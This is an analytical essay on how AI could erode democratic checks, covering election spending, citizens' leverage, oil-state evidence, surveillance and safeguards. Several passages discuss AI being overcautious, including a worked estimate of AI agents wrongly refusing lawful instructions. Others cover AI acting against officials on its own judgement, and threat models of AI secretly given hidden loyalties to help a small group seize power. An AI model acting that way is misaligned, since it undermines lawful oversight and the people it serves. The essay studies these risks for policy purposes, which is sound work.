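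New York City's experience suggests that compulsory audits also need competent inspectors. Since 2023, the city has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. The city department that enforces this requirement reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that they had examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

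### The industry's money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers and their investors can also influence who writes the rules by spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules. The New York Times reported that month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. These raised, donated and planned sums totalled $210 million more than eight months before the November elections.

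This is small compared with the more than $7 billion that campaigns spent on advertising, but a group can concentrate its money on a few races. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Some of its ads attacked his earlier job at the software company Palantir rather than his AI bill, so voters could not easily tell what the dispute was about. Other legislators could tell, and they may hesitate to propose a similar law even if the spending changes few votes.

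The companies disagree with each other, so their money does not all support the same side, but both sides depend on businesses that the resulting laws would regulate. Legislators who also rely on those businesses for technical advice have little basis for judging it. Congress had its own source of such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995. The office's budget was then about $22 million a year, and reviving it would cost far less than the industry spent on this election.

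## Keeping those in power dependent on citizens' cooperation

Laws on AI, elections and surveillance restrain a government only if it would lose something by breaking them. One thing governments have long risked losing is people's cooperation. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, work in the economy, staff offices and fight wars, so citizens could demand something in return. If AI did much of this work, governments would have less to lose by ignoring citizens.

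### The argument from citizens' leverage

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers.
2. Citizens could withhold what governments needed, so rulers gave them rights and services in exchange.
3. AI that replaces citizens in these roles makes their cooperation less valuable.
4. Governments therefore have less reason to respond to citizens, even if elections continue.

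In a 1990 book on European states, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who wanted to wage war had to bargain with the people who could fund it and fight in it, and that representative institutions partly grew out of these bargains. In a later example, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Supporters argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote.

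Most of the evidence for the fourth step comes from research on oil-funded states by Michael Ross and other political scientists. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) combine these ideas and apply them to AI, arguing that a state's dependence on its people may do more than elections to keep it serving them. In their scenario, people still vote, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and to carry those laws out. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a state that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind its rivals, and companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that citizens' leverage can weaken long before AI replaces everyone.

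Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $85 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half of all workers strike for a month, the government loses about $3.5 billion. If wage taxes raised only $25 billion and taxes on AI companies raised most of the rest, the same strike would cost the government about $1 billion, and the AI companies could keep operating.

History only partly supports the claim that people gain political influence when a state depends on them. They gain it only if they can withhold their cooperation together. The Soviet Union needed its workers and conscripts as much as any democracy did, but gave them little say because they could not organise. Kulveit and colleagues mention public education as something states provided because they depended on their citizens. Yet Agustina Paglayan, whose research they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schools after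 civil conflicts to teach obedience.

The third step is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They think AI may be different because it could also do the new jobs that people used to move into. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment would probably cause political conflict while people still had votes and many employers still needed them.

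### What oil-funded states show

Oil lets a government raise a lot of money without taxing many people. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the expected result as "no taxation, no representation". An autocrat can use the money to keep taxes low and public spending high, which reduces pressure for democracy, and to buy the loyalty of the armed forces.

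Haber and Menaldo (2009) challenged this account in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Because countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, rather than comparing countries with one another. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. In the version published in 2011, they judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

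Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil strongly hindered democratisation after about 1980. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Many of Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

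Andersen and Ross have the better case. They got similar results with any dividing year from 1982 to 1990, so their finding doesn't depend on the choice of 1980. Lall reanalysed the data with a different way of handling missing values and also found the effect only after the nationalisations.

If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index were about 0.09 higher than the general trend among these countries predicted. For the 22 whose production peaked after 1980, the gain was about 0.13. Government revenue fell by around 10 percent of national income within ten years of the peak, and protests for democracy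 became more common.

This fits the argument from leverage, though Andersen and colleagues are cautious about inferring cause and effect because other events might have coincided with the peaks. They also report that 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their peak, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many countries without oil were becoming more democratic too.

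Evidence from oil-producing countries is more informative about how autocracies survive than about how democracies decline. Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

Who receives the money also matters. Oil had little visible effect on democracy when private companies kept the profits, and AI profits go to private companies first. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as an oil-funded government does. It would also depend more on those companies, so citizens might lose influence to the companies rather than to the state.

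### Leverage without economic need

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the fourth step. Most no longer work, few could fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Politicians still hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Courts can also protect people with no economic power, as when legal challenges by two benefit recipients forced the Australian government to abandon Robodebt's income averaging.

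Organising also gives citizens leverage. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They found that 53 percent of the mainly non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They think one reason is that large, peaceful crowds make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

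Votes, law and organisation can therefore protect people who are not needed economically, but each depends on other people's cooperation. Officials have to count the votes and hand over power, ministries have to obey the courts, and soldiers have to hesitate before firing on a crowd. An established democracy could probably survive a large fall in citizens' economic importance as long as enough officials and soldiers refused to break the law, so it is especially important to ask what happens if machines replace them too.

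### Fewer people to refuse

South Korea's martial law failed partly because a commander did not carry out an order. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other officers took over. The army killed hundreds of people, possibly more, and a court-martial sent Xu to prison.

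Automation can make an unlawful order more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people who must obey it. Suppose an order will succeed only if 20 commanders all obey, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. If automation reduces the number of commanders to three, the chance rises to 73 percent. Real officers don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and fear can make them all obey, but a leader who needs fewer of them still has fewer possible refusals to worry about.

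In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone who helps build such systems could give them a hidden loyalty.
- A few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

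The people involved might be heads of government, military officers or executives of an AI company.

This is a forecast, and no known coup has succeeded in this way. Armies and police forces still need large numbers of people, and a leader who began replacing them would give opponents time to react. Courts, legislatures and journalists can use AI too, for instance to look for signs of a plot. But the danger could arrive sooner than the gradual one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because AI would need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop the plan, rather than most workers.

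### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some of the best data on AI and repression come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. It identifies the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies, then compares local areas called prefectures quarter by quarter.

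Unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as economic change, might have caused both, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China. This gave estimates of 0.35 to 0.38. However, the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was only 0.24.

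It was harder to find out whether facial recognition reduced unrest, because places with more unrest also buy more of it. The researchers therefore studied the effect of weather that made unrest more likely. In prefectures that had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local government.

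Surveillance cameras alone did not have this effect. In prefectures with more of both cameras and facial recognition, unrest varied much less with the weather, but it was higher under average conditions, perhaps because the places with the most unrest had bought the most equipment. The study is therefore better evidence that the technology dampens sudden outbreaks than that it reduces unrest overall.

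The technology was not assigned at random, and a government that is good at preventing protests may also be good at suppressing news of them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also say their results do not mean that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

Police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This suggests that a government has already used AI to reduce its need for police officers, but it does not show that the officers who were not hired would have refused an order.

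### Protecting officials and inspectors

The most familiar way to protect officials' ability to refuse unlawful orders is to make it hard to fire them for doing so. The United States began filling federal jobs by merit instead of party loyalty in 1883. In February 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 career officials who influence policy into a category without the usual right to appeal dismissal.

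Job protection also makes bad officials harder to remove. Lifetime tenure may matter less than hiring on merit. Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell compared 52 countries and found less corruption where governments hired officials on merit, but no clear benefit from secure careers. They did not study whether secure officials are more likely to refuse unlawful orders.

The main democratic objection to protecting officials is that they can obstruct a government that voters chose to change things. Officials loyal to the previous government have done this in Poland. Germany deals with this by giving civil servants a procedure for objecting to orders. An official who thinks an order is unlawful must tell her superior, and then the next superior up. If both confirm the order, she has to carry it out and is no longer responsible for it, unless it would be a recognisable crime or violate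 human dignity. An elected government can therefore overrule a cautious official on a disputed point of law.

These protections do nothing if software takes over the official's job. A legislature could therefore list a few acts that only a person may carry out, such as detaining someone, using force against a crowd or stopping a vote count. Agencies would have to keep enough trained staff for these tasks, which would reduce the savings from automation.

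Independent inspectors can find abuses that officials inside an agency are afraid to report. After President Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice, a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. Congress could protect inspectors better by requiring a specific and serious reason for dismissal, although courts might find that this limits the president's powers too much.

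To check whether an AI system has received an unlawful order, inspectors need a complete record of its instructions that the agency cannot edit. They also need staff who can interpret these records, and hiring them costs much more than storing the records. Secret operations are harder to inspect, but they can still be subject to outside control. In Britain, warrants for the most intrusive surveillance have generally needed approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner since 2018.

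### Limiting surveillance

Surveillance can stop people from organising before they face a soldier. In 2025, Orbán's government in Hungary passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. More than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June, by the organisers' estimate, and police later said they would not fine them. The march was safer because so many people joined it, since a few hundred would have been easier to identify and punish.

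The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Its rules are looser for searching recorded video, which a government can use to identify marchers just as well the day after a protest. In the United States, government agencies can still buy location records without a warrant.

Strict limits on facial recognition make it harder to catch criminals. London's Metropolitan Police credits live facial recognition with more than 900 arrests in the year to September 2025. One compromise is to let police search for named suspects with a judge's permission, require them to delete everyone else's data immediately, and forbid searches of political gatherings except to investigate a specific serious crime. Such rules would help even against a government intent on repression, though the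 main objection to them is that it would ignore them. A government without a database of faces needs time and money to build one, and a court or a journalist may notice the attempt.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse orders that a conscientious soldier or official would refuse. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power.

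Some companies already have rules against their AI systems helping with illegitimate seizures of power. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse such help to anyone, including Anthropic itself, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic says the document does not apply to some models trained for specialised uses, and no general law requires the AI systems governments use to refuse unlawful orders.

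Twenty copies of the same AI model will usually reach the same judgement about an order, whereas 20 human commanders may disagree. A well-trained model could therefore block an unlawful order completely, but a badly trained or secretly altered one would obey it everywhere at once. Agencies would need to test the exact version they use and retest it after every update. Having systems from different developers check the most serious orders would also help.

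A model that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones too. Suppose a government's AI agents receive a million instructions a year, of which 20 are seriously unlawful. A model that refuses 19 of those 20 and wrongly refuses one in a thousand lawful instructions would refuse about 1,019 in total, nearly all of them lawful. If an official spent ten minutes on each refusal, reviewing them would take about 170 hours a year. A government could handle that workload, but people could die if a model wrongly refused an instruction during a flood or an attack.

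AI systems that refuse orders could also obstruct an elected government. A developer could write its own political views into the definition of an unlawful order, and a new government might inherit systems that would not carry out its policies. It would be safer for the legislature to define the orders a model must refuse and to keep the list short. The model should only decline and report the order to a designated person, since a machine that acted against officials on its own judgement would itself be dangerous. For most refusals, a named official could override the model by signing a record that goes to an inspector. For the gravest acts, such as arresting legislators, the override should need approval from a court or another independent body.

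Even a well-designed rule can fail, because a model may not recognise an unlawful plan that someone has divided into harmless-looking steps, and a government with full control of a model can retrain it. A model that follows the law will also follow laws passed by a captured parliament. When El Salvador's Congress voted to replace the constitutional court's judges, such a model would not have stopped it if it treated the vote as lawful.

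### Sharing control over powerful systems

If one person can change the instructions of every AI system in an army or police force, that person decides whether those systems refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single leader control such systems and that several institutions have access to the most capable AI. Legislatures and courts could then check the government's claims with tools as good as the government's.

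Some democracies already divide control over military force between the government and parliament. In Germany, parliament normally has to approve armed missions abroad, though in an emergency the government can act first and ask for approval afterwards. A similar rule could require a legislative committee that includes opposition members to consent before anyone changes what military AI may do inside the country. No major democracy appears to have such a rule yet.

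Shared control takes time, and a rival state without it could act faster. This objection is strong for missile defence, where a delay of minutes matters, but much weaker for the use of military systems against a country's own citizens, which should rarely be urgent. Shared control can also fail if the same party fills every post with a say in the decision. Requiring opposition members to agree would help, but it would also let them block a lawful change.

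### Keeping citizens materially important

A government could try to preserve citizens' economic leverage by making sure that it still needs their money. Todd Moss and others at the Center for Global Development developed a proposal for oil-rich countries to pay oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back. The same approach could work for revenue from AI. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year by taxing AI companies and has 50 million adults. It could pay each adult $2,000 and collect $1,000 back in tax. The government would have $50 billion, the same as if it had kept half from the start, but every adult would see $1,000 go to the state and might ask how it was spent.

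An experiment by Laura Paler in an Indonesian district gives some support to the view that taxation makes citizens more demanding. She led some participants to think of the local budget as coming from their own taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group were more willing to monitor how officials spent it. The experiment doesn't show that officials respond to citizens' demands.

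Alaska has the best-known programme of regular payments from resource wealth. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, most recently $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full amount, but legislators have usually approved less because the state needs the money for schools and other services.

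Alaska's dividend gave residents something to defend, but their power to defend it came from their votes. Workers have leverage because they can withhold something the state needs. Receiving a payment gives citizens no such leverage, and the state can stop paying or even threaten to cut off its opponents. Shares in AI companies, held in citizens' own names, would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, since owners could sue. But poorer people might soon sell them, and a government that controlled the courts could still confiscate them.
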